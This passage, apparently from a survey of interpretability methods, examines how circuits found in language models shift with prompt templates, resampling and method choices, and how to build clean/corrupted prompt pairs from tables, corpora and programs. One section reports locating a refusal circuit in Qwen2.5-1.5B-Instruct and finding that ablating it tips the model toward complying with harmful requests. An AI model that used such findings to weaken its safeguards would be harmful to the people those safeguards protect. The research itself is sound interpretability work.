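Averaging hides differences between prompts, so several teams have computed scores for single prompts or narrow subtasks and looked for clusters. Wu and colleagues scored 1,000 agreement sentences one at a time in GPT-2 small. The circuits fell into two groups by template, with many edges shared within each group and almost none shared between them. Templates also affected the circuits for IOI and greater-than, and those in Pythia-160M.

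Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, because people can phrase a task in endless ways. They also tested models trained to have very few nonzero weights, hoping that fewer connections would make different templates use the same circuit. In these models, the circuits for different templates did overlap more. But the overlap between circuits for unrelated tasks rose by a similar amount, so each component may simply have been involved in more tasks.

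Most of this evidence concerns which edges the search selects, and the model might do the same thing through different edges. But Wu and colleagues give one example where the difference mattered. They patched a circuit that favoured plural verbs on one sentence, and the same intervention made the model favour singular verbs on another.

Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, examined IOI with a method called ACC++, short for attention-causal communication. It traces a circuit from a single prompt and needs no corrupted version:

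1. Find the components that directly raise the logit of the right answer.
2. For each attention head among them, split the residual stream into the contributions of earlier components, along the directions to which the head responds.
3. Estimate how much each contribution raised the head's attention to the relevant token, and remove the largest ones until that attention falls below a threshold.
4. Treat the removed contributions as the head's incoming edges, and repeat the process for any heads that produced them.

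Franco and colleagues wrote 3,000 prompts, with 100 for each combination of 15 wordings and two name orders. In GPT-2 small, the circuits split mainly by name order, that is, by whether the answer or the repeated name came first. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size and architecture, they split by wording, and name order made little difference. In Gemma-2 2B, they split only weakly by either.

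A researcher can't know in advance which features of a template matter, and those that matter in one model may not matter in another. In GPT-2 small, for example, the usual practice of balancing the two name orders in IOI datasets averages two families of circuits together.

The families were clearer when Franco and colleagues compared both the edge each signal travelled along and its direction in the residual stream than when they compared heads or edges alone. The same edge can therefore carry different information on different prompts, which a list of shared edges would miss. They propose describing each family by the real circuit that is most similar on average to the others in it, rather than a blend of several.

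Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, found similar families in arithmetic, along with differences in accuracy. Sun divided addition in Gemma-2-2B into 64 subtasks by the number of digits in each operand, from one to eight, then ranked all the edges by importance for each subtask and measured the correlation between the rankings. At a correlation cut-off of 0.6, the subtasks formed about five families, such as sums of two equally long numbers and sums in which the first number is longer.

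The number of families depends heavily on the cut-off. At 0.4 there was only one, so the subtasks have much in common, and near 1 each subtask was its own family. The accuracy figures are better evidence that at least some of the divisions are real. The model was generally better at sums whose first number was longer, and reversing the lengths of the two numbers sometimes changed its accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. A single method for addition should not be so sensitive to the order of the numbers. Still, the model's errors on harder sums may have made the edge rankings noisier, which alone would lower the correlations.

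### Sorting prompts before averaging

Rai and colleagues propose data-driven circuit discovery, which separates the prompts into groups first and then finds a circuit for each group. Their implementation scores every edge with EAP-IG on each prompt and keeps the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total score. It then compresses these sets to 20 numbers per prompt, groups prompts with similar numbers, and runs ordinary circuit discovery on each group.

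The method separated unrelated tasks completely. Among variants of a single task, it did best on the seven pairs whose circuits had failed to transfer in either direction. All of the IOI prompts and 87–99% of the entity-binding prompts fell into clusters dominated by one variant, compared with 50% for random assignment.

But the circuits from these clusters divided the work clearly in only four of the seven cases, and more weakly in a fifth. Random splits produced a division in two of the seven. For the other 129 pairs, the clusters were not consistently better than random splits. The method therefore detects the starkest differences but often misses partial ones, which are much more common.

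When the clustering algorithm chose the number of clusters within a task, it made too many, so Rai and colleagues set the number to match the variants they had written. A researcher would not normally know that number. They treat the clusters as hypotheses to test and leave open how to assign a new prompt to a cluster. Clustering also can't reveal a mechanism that the model uses only on sentences outside the dataset.

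### How much a new sample changes the circuit

A circuit may also change because the researcher drew different prompts from the same source. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) used exact patching to measure the effect of every edge in GPT-2 small, one prompt at a time. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often close to half its mean. This variation can't come from approximation, so an edge's importance differs from prompt to prompt. With EAP's estimates, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

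They then used EAP-IG to find circuits in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, and varied the prompts in several ways. Bootstrap resampling draws prompts at random from the existing dataset and can draw the same prompt more than once. The table shows results averaged over models and tasks.

| How the prompts varied | Jaccard overlap between circuits | Prompts on which the circuit and the model disagree |
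|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap resampling | 0.561 | 44% |
| New datasets from the same generator | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 15% |

The rows do not cover the same tasks, so although paraphrasing seems to matter less than resampling, this does not necessarily contradict the results of Wu and colleagues. Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the prompts for agreement, the task on which Wu and colleagues found almost no overlap between two groups of templates. Méloux and colleagues also averaged over whole datasets, while Wu and colleagues compared single sentences. Bootstrap resampling is a fairly harsh test, because a bootstrap dataset omits about 37% of the original prompts on average.

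Some of the circuits were also very small, so a difference of one edge can noticeably lower their overlap. In one comparison, Méloux and colleagues varied the scoring and ablation settings for IOI in the instruction-tuned Llama and obtained circuits of 3 to 12 edges. Two seven-edge circuits that differ in a single edge share six of eight distinct edges, an overlap of 0.75. The outputs of these IOI circuits also disagreed with the full model's on at least 69% of prompts. Low overlap between the circuits is a good reason to distrust the procedure that produced them, but it doesn't show that the model has several mechanisms, because none of the circuits reproduces the model's behaviour.

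The circuit found can also depend on the corrupted input. Méloux and colleagues replaced the corrupted prompts with noisy embeddings of the clean ones and varied the noise strength from 0.01 to 5. In GPT-2 small, the overlap between circuits was most erratic at a strength of about 0.2. They recommend testing a range of strengths, because a circuit that appears at only one may not describe how the model handles ordinary text.

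They also tentatively suggest that researchers call a circuit stable only if its average overlap is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap datasets. A circuit that falls short may only need more data. But several different circuits may satisfy the same criteria equally well, in which case no amount of data will single one out.

### Different edges, same computation

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested for this second possibility with their copying task. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five again, and the model should respond with the target. The corrupted prompt replaces the second copy of the five words with other random ones. The prompt format stayed fixed while the words varied across five conditions, one for each of four frequency bands and a control that mixed them. For each condition, they ran ACDC on three separate samples of prompts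 in each of five Pythia models, which gave the 75 circuits.

In the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, circuits from different word-frequency bands had an average overlap of 0.366, compared with 0.385 for circuits from separate samples of the same band. Across the five models, changing the band lowered the overlap by 0.013 to 0.032, a small but statistically reliable amount. Almost all of the variation between circuits also appeared when the band stayed the same, so the low overlap between bands is weak evidence that the model copies rare and common words in different ways.

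The circuits also worked on each other's prompts. A circuit from one sample of a band did as well on another sample of that band, with accuracy averaging between 99.0% and 101.7% of the original. To test whether the edges unique to a band helped that band in particular, Bayat Makou and colleagues added them to the edges that all five conditions shared. The resulting gain in accuracy on the other bands was 81–97% of the gain on the edges' own band.

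The edges common to all five conditions recovered only 71% of the full circuits' accuracy in the smallest model and 14% in the largest. The core that recovered at least 99% in the four models above 70 million parameters consists of edges found in at least three of the five conditions. When either of two edges would suffice, ACDC may keep one on one dataset and the other on the next, so an edge can be missing from some circuits even though the model uses it every time.

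Bayat Makou and colleagues call this phantom specialization, because the circuits look specialised but do the same work. To check that their tests could detect real specialisation, they trained small transformers in which the first token determines whether the model should copy a word from the prompt or look up a memorised answer. In six of these models, ablation confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and the lookup on MLP layers. Circuits for the two rules had an overlap of 0.211, compared with 0.789 for repeated runs on the same rule. The edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

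This result is consistent with the transfer failures that Rai and colleagues found, because Bayat Makou and colleagues changed the words but kept the sentence template the same. They found similar results for subject–verb agreement, where they again changed only the frequency of the nouns. Together, the two studies suggest that a model can use the same mechanism for rare and common words but different ones for, say, the first and last items in a list.

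Transfer was uneven even in the copying task. In the largest model, circuits found on rarer words were 92.1% accurate on common words, but circuits found on common words were only 71.7% accurate on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the rare-word circuits having more edges. A difference in size can't explain the 86 one-way transfers in the other study, where every circuit for a given model kept the same fraction of edges.

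A transfer test that is too lenient can also miss a failure. Many researchers evaluate a circuit with every connection from its selected components, including those the search rejected. Keeping the rejected connections raised the accuracy of the edges common to all five conditions by 22 to 85 percentage points. A circuit that depends on a particular template could therefore pass the test because of connections outside the circuit.

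### Settings other than the prompts

Prompts are only one of the choices that affect a circuit. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, estimated how much each choice matters by analysing IOI in GPT-2 small under 15,840 settings, following a plan fixed before the main run. The settings combined six ways of scoring edges, seven kinds of ablation, four prompt corruptions (which two of the ablations do not use), four metrics, three size thresholds, two prompt variants and five random samples of prompts. A fixed rule turned each circuit into a short statement of where it lies in the model and how many components it has, such as "early layers, distributed". Mahale modelled these statements on the technical documentation that the European Union's AI Act requires for high-risk systems.

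Under the threshold rule, more than half of the settings had no acceptable circuit. The other 7,561 each yielded a statement, and two of these statements chosen at random disagreed 73.2% of the time. The most common statement (41.1% of the total) described a widely distributed circuit in the early layers, and the next (28.5%) described a sparse one in the late layers. Mahale then compared only settings that shared one choice, to see how much fixing that choice would reduce the disagreement.

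| Choice held fixed | Remaining disagreement | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Metric | 0.594 | 0.138 |
| Ablation method | 0.701 | 0.030 |
| Way of scoring edges | 0.702 | 0.030 |
| Size threshold | 0.707 | 0.025 |
| Corruption | 0.709 | 0.022 |
| Prompt variant | 0.723 | 0.008 |
| Sample of prompts | 0.731 | 0.001 |

Agreeing on one corruption would therefore have settled very little, and agreeing on one prompt variant even less. Yet the interaction between ablation and corruption, meaning that the effect of one choice depends on the other, explained 78.8% of the variance in circuit size (measured on a logarithmic scale). If researchers fix the corruption but use different ablation methods, circuit sizes can still vary widely. The statements also sort sizes into only three classes, so a large change in size does not always change the statement.

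Circuit size had a greater effect than any single choice in the table. When Mahale compared only circuits with the same number of edges, disagreement fell from 73.2% to 27.5%, below the 42.3% for random circuits of the same sizes. Much of the 73.2% therefore comes from settings that produced circuits of very different sizes, from 10 edges to 10,000. But with size held fixed and left out of the statement, the settings still disagreed on the layers 27.1% of the time.

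These numbers depend on which options the grid included. Two prompt variants are a weak test of whether templates matter, and the choice of corruption cannot affect the two ablation methods that don't use it. One of the four metrics, comprehensiveness, supplied 52% of the surviving circuits because the threshold rule rejected most of the others. Still, the study shows that most of the disagreement remains when the prompts are held fixed, at least for one model on one task.

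Mahale also argues that the circuits are not interchangeable in the way phantom specialization would require. On average, two circuits were both right or both wrong on 60% of prompts. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what the circuits' accuracies would produce by chance, was only 0.015.

This is weaker evidence against phantom specialization than it appears. If two circuits are each right on 95% of prompts and their errors are independent, they agree on about 90% of prompts but their kappa is zero. Either circuit could still replace the other on almost all prompts. Mahale's grid also includes very small circuits that were right only about half the time, and low agreement among those does not show that accurate circuits use different computations. The circuits that Bayat Makou and colleagues compared all kept at least 80% of the full model's accuracy, except for those in the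 smallest model.

### Which part better pairs could fix

Whether better pairs would help depends on why the circuits differ, and these experiments are not equally able to identify the cause.

| Experiment | Different wiring | Different computation | Estimation noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare edges across templates (Wu and colleagues, Franco and colleagues) | Measured directly | Not established by edges alone, though the direction of a signal gives some evidence | Visible only in a comparison with prompts from the same template |
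| Test a circuit on another variant (Rai and colleagues) | Measured separately | Strongest evidence when both directions fail | Covers the choice of test prompts, but not the prompts used to find the circuit |
| Repeat the search on resampled prompts (Méloux and colleagues) | Measured directly | Not tested | Measured directly |
| Repeat the search and exchange the circuits (Bayat Makou and colleagues) | Measured directly | Tested, for word frequency | Measured directly |
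| Vary many settings at once (Mahale) | Measured directly | Tested only through agreement on single prompts | Measured by changing the sample |

More pairs would reduce the estimation noise. If the standard deviation of an edge's effect is half its mean, averaging over 100 independent pairs leaves an uncertainty of about 5% of the mean. If the standard deviation equals the mean, as it roughly can with EAP, the uncertainty is 10%, and reducing it to 5% takes 400 pairs. A template script can generate these with little effort. But more pairs will not correct errors that EAP makes consistently, and an edge close to the cut-off may still move in and out of the circuit.

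A circuit found on one kind of sentence may not work on another. A wider range of templates can show where a circuit stops working, though it can't make the model use a single mechanism. To find where it fails, 50 prompts from each of 20 templates would be more useful than 1,000 from one, as long as the researcher scores each template separately. Otherwise the average score could combine results from several mechanisms, as it did with addition and entity binding.

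Better pairs would also prevent some measurement failures, such as the one with the coloured boxes, where Qwen scored almost the same on clean and corrupted prompts. Comparing the two scores before the search would have caught that problem.

Other differences would remain no matter how good the pairs were. If two routes through the model can do the same job, the search may select either one, so Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend running it at least three times and keeping the edges found in most runs. Researchers would also still have to choose a metric and an ablation method. In Mahale's grid, the metric alone accounted for more of the disagreement than the corruption, the prompt variant and the sample of prompts combined.

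## Deriving pairs from tables, knowledge bases and annotated corpora

Many datasets already contain the information a researcher would otherwise have to invent. A table of countries lists their capitals, and an annotated newspaper article marks which statement gives the reason for another. If each record lists an example's attributes, a script can use one record for the clean prompt and search for a second that differs only in the chosen attribute. The second record supplies the corrupted prompt and its answer.

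### Choosing a partner row

Suppose a researcher wants to know how a model recalls capital cities and has the table below. The token counts are illustrative.

| Country | Capital | Continent | Tokens in the country's name |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Paris | Europe | 1 |
| Italy | Rome | Europe | 1 |
| Liechtenstein | Vaduz | Europe | 3 |
| Japan | Tokyo | Asia | 1 |
| China | Beijing | Asia | 1 |

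The template is "The capital of {country} is", so the first row gives the clean prompt "The capital of France is" and the answer "Paris". The partner row must have a different capital, the same continent and a country name with the same number of tokens. Liechtenstein's name has too many tokens, and Japan and China are on another continent. That leaves Italy, which gives the corrupted prompt "The capital of Italy is" and the answer "Rome". Five rows can form 20 ordered pairs, but only four pass every check: France with Italy, Japan with China, and the reverse of each.

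A script that takes any other row with the right token count might pair France with Japan, which changes the continent as well as the capital. An attention head could carry no information about individual countries but add 1 to the logit of every European capital when the prompt names a European country, and likewise for Asia. If the partner is Italy, the head's output is the same on both prompts, so patching it has no effect. If the partner is Japan, the head adds 1 to the logit of "Paris" on the clean prompt and 1 to the logit of "Tokyo" on the corrupted one. Copying its corrupted output into the clean run then lowers the logit difference between "Paris" and "Tokyo" by 2, and the head looks like part of the mechanism for recalling capitals. The token counts match and the model may answer both prompts correctly, so only the continent column reveals the problem.

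Some attributes can't vary alone. If the template is "{country} is on the continent of", France and Japan make a valid pair, but their capitals also differ, as they would for any two countries in the table. The best the researcher can do is use many European and Asian countries, so that effects specific to one capital tend to average out.

Each additional column to match also reduces the number of possible partners. Suppose a table has 200 rows and each attribute independently splits them in half. Matching on five attributes leaves about six candidates for each row, while matching on eight leaves fewer than one. A script also can't match on a column the table doesn't have. France and Italy differ in language, population and how often they appear in the model's training data, none of which is in this table.

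### From a spreadsheet to a set of pairs

CircuitKIT, the library that Seth and colleagues released in July 2026, automates much of this process:

1. The user writes one template for the clean prompt and one for its answer, with column names as placeholders. One of the library's own examples is "The capital of {country} is", with "{capital}" as the answer.
2. For an algorithm that compares two prompts, the user also writes templates for the corrupted prompt and its answer.
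3. The library fills in the templates one row at a time.
4. It splits both prompts into tokens and deals with any pair whose lengths differ.
5. It works out which answers to compare and passes the pairs to the discovery algorithm.

Both prompts in a pair are filled from the same row, so these templates don't select a second row to supply the contrast. In the capitals example, the user would first add columns such as "other_country" and "other_capital", fill them from a suitable row, and write the corrupted template as "The capital of {other_country} is". The user still has to choose the other country, such as Italy rather than Japan. If a table has no such columns, the library can try to edit the clean prompts automatically or use an algorithm that needs only clean prompts.

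By default, the library drops pairs of unequal length. It can also add neutral tokens to the question part of the corrupted prompt or leave the pairs as they are. Padding keeps the pair, but only one prompt then contains filler, so a component that responds to filler may get a high score.

The user can skip the templates for datasets on Hugging Face, a site that hosts public models and data. The library infers from the columns whether the dataset contains, for example, questions with answers, multiple-choice questions or sentences with class labels, and selects the columns for the prompt and the answer.

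Such a dataset then goes through checks before the user spends computing time on discovery. Some cover several of the requirements for hand-written pairs: equal token counts, single-token answers, a model that is right often enough, and a large enough logit difference. Others test for duplicate pairs and for answers that are too unevenly distributed. The result is green if the data pass, yellow if discovery may be noisy, and red if the data are unsuitable. It comes with suggested repairs and a list of compatible algorithms.

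None of Seth and colleagues' core checks tests whether the two prompts differ in only one attribute, so a dataset that pairs France with Japan could pass.

### What the length filter removes

Seth and colleagues tried the template method on a 334-row table that comes with the library. It contains harmless requests, harmful requests and yes-or-no answers, where "No" means the model refuses. They wanted to find the components of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct that lead to refusal, so they used the harmful request as the clean prompt and the harmless one as the corrupted prompt. The score was the logit of "No" minus the logit of "Yes".

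The library dropped 69 pairs because the two prompts differed in length, and kept 265. With these, EAP-IG found a circuit that recovered 85% of the gap between harmful and harmless requests in the patching test. The circuit scored 1.71 times as high as a random subgraph of the same size and 1.44 times as high as a subgraph chosen for its large weights. These ratios compare raw scores rather than shares of the gap. Both comparison subgraphs scored close to the level for harmless requests, so they recovered little of the gap.

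Discovery and evaluation took 4.5 minutes and required no custom code for pairing. But the circuit contained 256 of the model's 364 components, or 70%, so it narrows down the source of refusal only slightly. When Seth and colleagues ran a harsher test with zero ablation, the score for harmful requests fell below the normal score for harmless ones, so the circuit alone favoured complying. They used a single random seed, so it is unclear how much the circuit would change with another sample.

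The pairs are also less closely matched than France and Italy. The filter ensures that the two requests have the same length, but not that they match in topic or wording, so some of the 70% may be components that respond to those differences.

Dropping 69 rows removes 21% of the table, and the remaining rows may not be representative, because a request's meaning can affect its length. A request made harmful by an added phrase, such as a stated purpose, will usually be longer than its harmless counterpart, so the filter will remove the pair. A pair that differs in one noun is more likely to survive. Suppose 100 of the 334 rows had an added phrase and 60 of the 69 dropped rows were among them. Their share would fall from 30% to 15%, and the circuit would mostly reflect how the model responds to single alarming words.

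Seth and colleagues do not compare the dropped rows with the others, so readers cannot tell whether this happened. A researcher could compare the two groups' topics, lengths and refusal rates, and could also test the finished circuit on the 69 dropped requests with mean ablation, which needs no aligned partner.

The filter also depends on the tokenizer, so it may keep different rows of the same table for two models. A difference between their circuits could then come from the data rather than the models. Using only the rows that align under both tokenizers avoids this.

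### Pairs from factual records

Collections of facts work like the capitals table on a larger scale. CounterFact, which Meng, Bau and colleagues released with their ROME study, stores a subject, a relation such as "capital of", the true answer and a false answer that researchers try to write into the model. To make a corrupted prompt, a researcher needs another subject with the same relation, because the false answer leaves the prompt unchanged.

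In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained language models to predict the results of activation patching, including whether the answer would change and what it would become. They used pairs such as "Paris is the capital of" and "Rome is the capital of". Their training sets contained tens of thousands of examples, too many to write by hand in practice. A model trained to explain its own computations generally explained them better than a different model trained to do so.

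Some pairs in a large set may be uninformative. Li and colleagues divided the layers into four blocks and patched one block at a time to get enough cases in which the answer changed, so their method locates the fact only roughly.

Requiring the subjects to have the same number of tokens also reduces the number of usable pairs. Zhang and Nanda's retest of ROME, for example, had only 145. A shared relation does not control for other differences between the subjects. A script that selects only by relation could pair Paris with Tokyo as easily as with Rome, another European capital.

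### Sentences generated from a grammar

Linguists have built large sets of sentence pairs to test whether models follow the rules of grammar. The best known is BLiMP, which *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) describes as 67 sets of 1,000 pairs, all generated from templates. One sentence in each pair is grammatical and the other isn't. A pair in this style would be "The keys near the cabinet are old" and "The keys near the cabinet is old". A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability.

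Many of these pairs are unsuitable for activation patching. The two example sentences are identical up to the verb, so the model has the same activations on both when it predicts the verb, and patching between them changes nothing. The pair supplies one prompt with a right and a wrong answer, but no corrupted prompt.

Even for that purpose, the two sentences should differ only in their last token, so that a left-to-right model can be scored on one prediction. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* that only six of the 67 sets meet this condition. They did not need corrupted prompts because they removed edges by setting them to zero.

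BLiMP can also be used to test components that researchers have already found. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) amplified the outputs of three attention heads in Pythia-1B and measured accuracy on BLiMP. Accuracy rose or held steady on sentences like "who did she see", where a word at the front belongs in a gap later on. Among agreement sentences, it rose only on those with a distracting phrase between the subject and the verb. The study used only pairs with equal token counts, because a difference in length can skew the comparison of two sentences' probabilities.

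To make a corrupted prompt for subject-verb agreement, a researcher must change something before the verb. *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) adapts BLiMP to contrast "These students who loved the Borgias" with "This student who loved the Borgias". The two prompts need different verb forms, but they differ in two words because "these" has to agree with "students". The comparison therefore includes components that get the number from "these".

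Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, started instead from SyntaxGym, a smaller collection of grammar tests. They needed both sentences of a pair to be grammatical, and SyntaxGym's format made such pairs easier to build. It divides every sentence into labelled regions, such as the subject, the preposition and the verb, and provides several versions of each sentence:

| Start of the sentence | Verb | Grammatical? |
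|---|---|---|
| The author near the senators | is | Yes |
| The author near the senators | are | No |
| The authors near the senator | is | No |
| The authors near the senator | are | Yes |

Arora and colleagues kept the grammatical versions and turned the regions into slots. A script makes each pair by filling the subject slot with a singular noun in one prompt and a plural noun in the other, and every other slot with the same words in both. This gives "The author near the senators", followed by "is", and "The authors near the senators", followed by "are". The original tests have fewer than 50 items each, but words from different items can be combined, so a template with 20 subjects, 10 prepositions and 20 other nouns could produce 4,000 pairs. Arora and colleagues removed by hand any words that would have led to doubtful sentences. They ended up with 29 tasks, all but one from SyntaxGym.

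The labels don't solve every problem with hand-written pairs. As with "keys" and "cabinet", changing only the subject also changes whether the two nouns match in number, and someone still has to decide whether the script should change "senators" too.

The regions do help with token alignment. Arora and colleagues patched the activation at the last token of a region, so they could keep pairs where the subject has one token in one prompt and two in the other. This works for experiments that patch one region at a time, but not for methods like EAP that subtract activations at every position.

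They used the pairs to compare ways of finding a direction in a model's activations that represents a grammatical feature. They needed many pairs because they used 400 to find each direction and 100 others to test it. The largest effects came from distributed alignment search, which adjusts the direction until swapping it between prompts produces the desired output. In Pythia-6.9B its average effect was 9.95 on a logarithmic scale, compared with 3.42 for a linear probe.

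As a control, they replaced the correct continuations with arbitrary words such as "dog" and "give". Distributed alignment search could often make the model produce these too, although they don't follow from the grammar of the prompt. After subtracting the control, distributed alignment search scored 2.48 and the probe scored 3.79. Much of the search's advantage therefore came from its ability to force an output, even with well-matched pairs.

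The tasks also let researchers follow a feature through a sentence. "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed" can continue with "any", but the same sentence beginning with "The" needs a word like "some". In Pythia-1B, the information about "No" moved to "that" in the early layers, to "has" in the middle layers and to "landed" in the later ones. Earlier in training, the information moved more directly, and the intermediate steps appeared one at a time as training continued.

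### When a corpus supplies half of the pair

Annotated corpora contain labelled sentences that people wrote for other purposes. In the Penn Discourse Treebank (PDTB), a collection of newspaper articles, annotators marked how one statement relates to another and which word or phrase signals the relation. In "Bob is hungry, so he goes to the canteen", they would mark the two statements, the connective "so" and the relation (result).

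Miao and Kan (2025), in *Discursive Circuits*, made pairs from such records by changing the connective. The sentence then needs a different ending. For example, "Bob is hungry, but" could end with "the canteen is closed". The corpus contains only the original ending, so Miao and Kan had GPT-4o-mini write the new one from the first statement, the new connective and a definition of the relation.

Each prompt offers both endings as options, repeats the first statement and stops after the connective. GPT-4o-mini's endings tend to be plainer than the originals, but both endings appear in both prompts. A component that raises the probability of plainer endings therefore has a similar output on each prompt, and the subtraction mostly removes its effect. However, the connectives sometimes differ in length, so replacing "instead" with "in other words" moves the position at which the model makes its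 prediction.

Miao and Kan obtained 27,754 pairs from four annotated corpora, using five alternative connectives for each relation. One of them checked 40 pairs and found no errors. If those 40 were a random sample, the error rate could still be about 7%, or nearly 2,000 faulty pairs.

They fine-tuned GPT-2 medium on half of the PDTB pairs so that it would follow the format, then looked for circuits in it. The fine-tuned model chose the right ending about 80% of the time. Unlike most circuit researchers, they kept the examples it got wrong. For most relations, a circuit of about 200 edges, or 0.2% of the model's connections, reached a faithfulness of about 90%. Random circuits of that size had almost no faithfulness. A circuit for IOI levelled off at about 50%, so part of the score may reflect general prediction rather than an understanding of how statements relate.

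Circuits found on the PDTB also worked on corpora with other annotation schemes, including dialogues between people playing the board game Catan. With about 200 edges, they did nearly as well as circuits found on those corpora, but with 100 edges their faithfulness on the Catan dialogues was only about 50%. Some of the failures involved interjections such as "yay!!!!!" and sentences without a subject, which are both rare in newspapers.

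This tests transfer more broadly than a few variations of one template would, because the texts come from different genres. But every prompt used the same format, and Miao and Kan had trained the model on it. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether the same edges handle "so" and "but" in ordinary text, which doesn't list the possible endings.

### Rules that determine the new answer

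If a program generates the records, it can also calculate the answer to the corrupted prompt. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* does this for logic problems in which letters stand for statements. A typical problem states that A is true and gives rules such as "if A, then D". The program solves the problem and writes out each step, including the fact and rule it used.

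One set of pairs tests how a model chooses the next rule. The program picks a rule from the solution and another that the solution doesn't use. It copies the first rule into the second one's place, then gives the original a condition that is never met. A simplified example looks like this:

| | Clean prompt | Corrupted prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 4 | If A, then D | If Q, then D |
| Rule 7 | If M, then K | If A, then D |
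| Rule to apply after choosing A | Rule 4 | Rule 7 |

The conclusion is D in both prompts, but the model has to name a different rule. Other sets change a fact or the premise the model has just chosen. In another set, the solved examples at the start of the prompt go through the possible steps in a different order. This helps separate heads that follow the examples' strategy from heads that track a particular fact.

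The program guarantees a correct answer, but a change may still not affect the model. The researchers therefore kept only pairs whose clean and corrupted logit differences were at least 0.5 apart, which avoids dividing by a gap close to zero.

Patching 30 of the 1,024 attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, about 3%, was enough to test the circuit for each decision. Across the models, patching the same proportion of heads restored nearly all of the gap for choosing a premise or a rule, and roughly 60–85% for deciding when to stop adding premises. The heads that read the facts and rules were less concentrated, probably because several heads carry the same information. Heads that followed the order of steps in the examples had weaker and less consistent effects.

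To test whether the synthetic pairs revealed more than how a model handles artificial problems, the researchers switched off the main heads for all three decisions, about 3% of the total, and ran the models on two existing reasoning benchmarks. In phi-4, for example, accuracy fell to 35.0% on ProntoQA and 41.0% on ProofWriter, both close to chance. Switching off random heads reduced accuracy much less. Switching off the main heads also affected performance on a general-knowledge test, though usually less, so they are not exclusive to logic. Both reasoning benchmarks state their facts and rules explicitly, so it is unclear whether the heads matter as much when an argument is implicit.

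### Combining any question with any context

In the examples so far, each pair has two possible answers, one for each prompt. If the records separate the question from the text it refers to, a patch can also produce a third answer that is correct for neither prompt. *Look Before You Leap* (Variengien and Winsor, 2025) used this third answer to find where a model processes the question and where it retrieves the answer.

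The ORION collection contains 15 tasks, including questions about stories, translation and code. Each prompt has a small underlying table. For a story, the table might list Valencia as the city and Christopher as the main character. The question is a query on this table, such as "select the name where the role is city". Every question in a task works with every context, so a script can combine them freely and look up the right answer.

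Suppose prompt A tells a story set in Valencia and asks for the city. Prompt B tells a story about Bob in Paris and asks for the character's name. Variengien and Winsor copied the residual stream at A's last token into the run on B, one layer at a time. In Pythia-2.8B, the result on such prompts depended on the layer:

| Where they patched | Answer in this example | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Before layer 13 | Bob | The patch comes too early to affect the answer |
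| Layers 15 and 16 | Paris | The question comes from A, but the model still looks in B's story |
| After layer 27 | Valencia | The model has already retrieved A's answer |

The answer "Paris" shows that the patch separated the question from the story, whereas an ordinary pair would show only that the patch changes the answer. Of 106 combinations of model and task, 98 showed the same pattern, with the third answer receiving at least 70% of the normal probability. The models ranged from GPT-2 small to Llama 2 70B, and the main exceptions were large models on a simple pattern-copying task.

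The experiment patched only the last position, so it needed no token alignment. The two stories could differ in length, and the pattern held even when the question came before the story in one prompt and after it in the other. A set of 100 prompts therefore gives 9,900 ordered pairs, with no length filter to distort the sample. However, patching the whole residual stream at one position doesn't identify which heads are involved.

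Variengien and Winsor found that individual heads in Pythia-2.8B behaved less uniformly. Some heads helped to output the city only for particular cities, such as Cusco. The division between reading the question and finding the answer was stable, but the heads that produced the answer depended on details of the story. A researcher who used only a few cities could easily miss some of these heads or mistake them for general ones.

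### What people still decide

Records reduce the work per pair, but someone still has to decide how to turn them into an experiment. The 2023 preprint by Variengien and Winsor describes these decisions in unusual detail. They looked for problems that fit the table format, then used ChatGPT to write templates and lists of words to insert. Scripts combined these and enforced rules the researchers had chosen: every question had to suit every context, have exactly one answer and not share that answer with another question.

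The table shows who or what produced the text in each project, and which choices the records did not settle.

| Work | Source of the text | Attribute that varies | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seth and colleagues, refusal | A table of requests | Harmful or harmless | "No" against "Yes" |
| Arora and colleagues | SyntaxGym sentences, with words recombined | One grammatical feature | Odds of the two continuations |
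| Miao and Kan | Annotated texts, with new endings from GPT-4o-mini | The connective | Original ending against the new one |
| *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* | A program | A fact, a rule, a chosen premise or the order of steps | The two prompts' correct next tokens |
| Variengien and Winsor | Templates, mostly from ChatGPT | The question and the context | Probability of each of three answers |

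The template matters because records change the words in a sentence but not its structure. Filling "The capital of {country} is" from 200 rows gives 200 prompts that differ only in the country. The experiments on template variants suggest that a circuit found on these prompts may not work for "Which city is the capital of France?" Adding a second template would test this better than adding another 200 countries.

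A researcher also can't tell from a table's columns which attribute the model uses. They might match countries by continent because the table has that column, while the model relies on language, which the table leaves out. Different sources may not use the same attributes. To use texts with other annotation schemes, Miao and Kan had to decide which relations in those schemes corresponded to relations in the PDTB, for example that "explanation" in one scheme meant "reason" in the other.

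A table also leaves the choice of score to the researcher. If the table supplies "Paris" and "Rome" as the two answers, the researcher could compare them or add up the probability of all city names, a total that would hardly differ between the France and Italy prompts.

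## Editing prompts automatically and checking the pairs

Sometimes a researcher has only clean prompts, such as a list of questions with their answers. Software then has to write the corrupted half of each pair, either by applying a fixed editing rule or by using a language model to rewrite the prompt. Someone still has to check that the edit changed the answer and left the rest of the prompt comparable.

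### Five editing rules

CircuitKIT, the library by Seth and colleagues, has ten editing rules, five of which a user can select by name in a task's settings. The table gives an example edit for each of those five.

| Rule | Original prompt | Edited prompt | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
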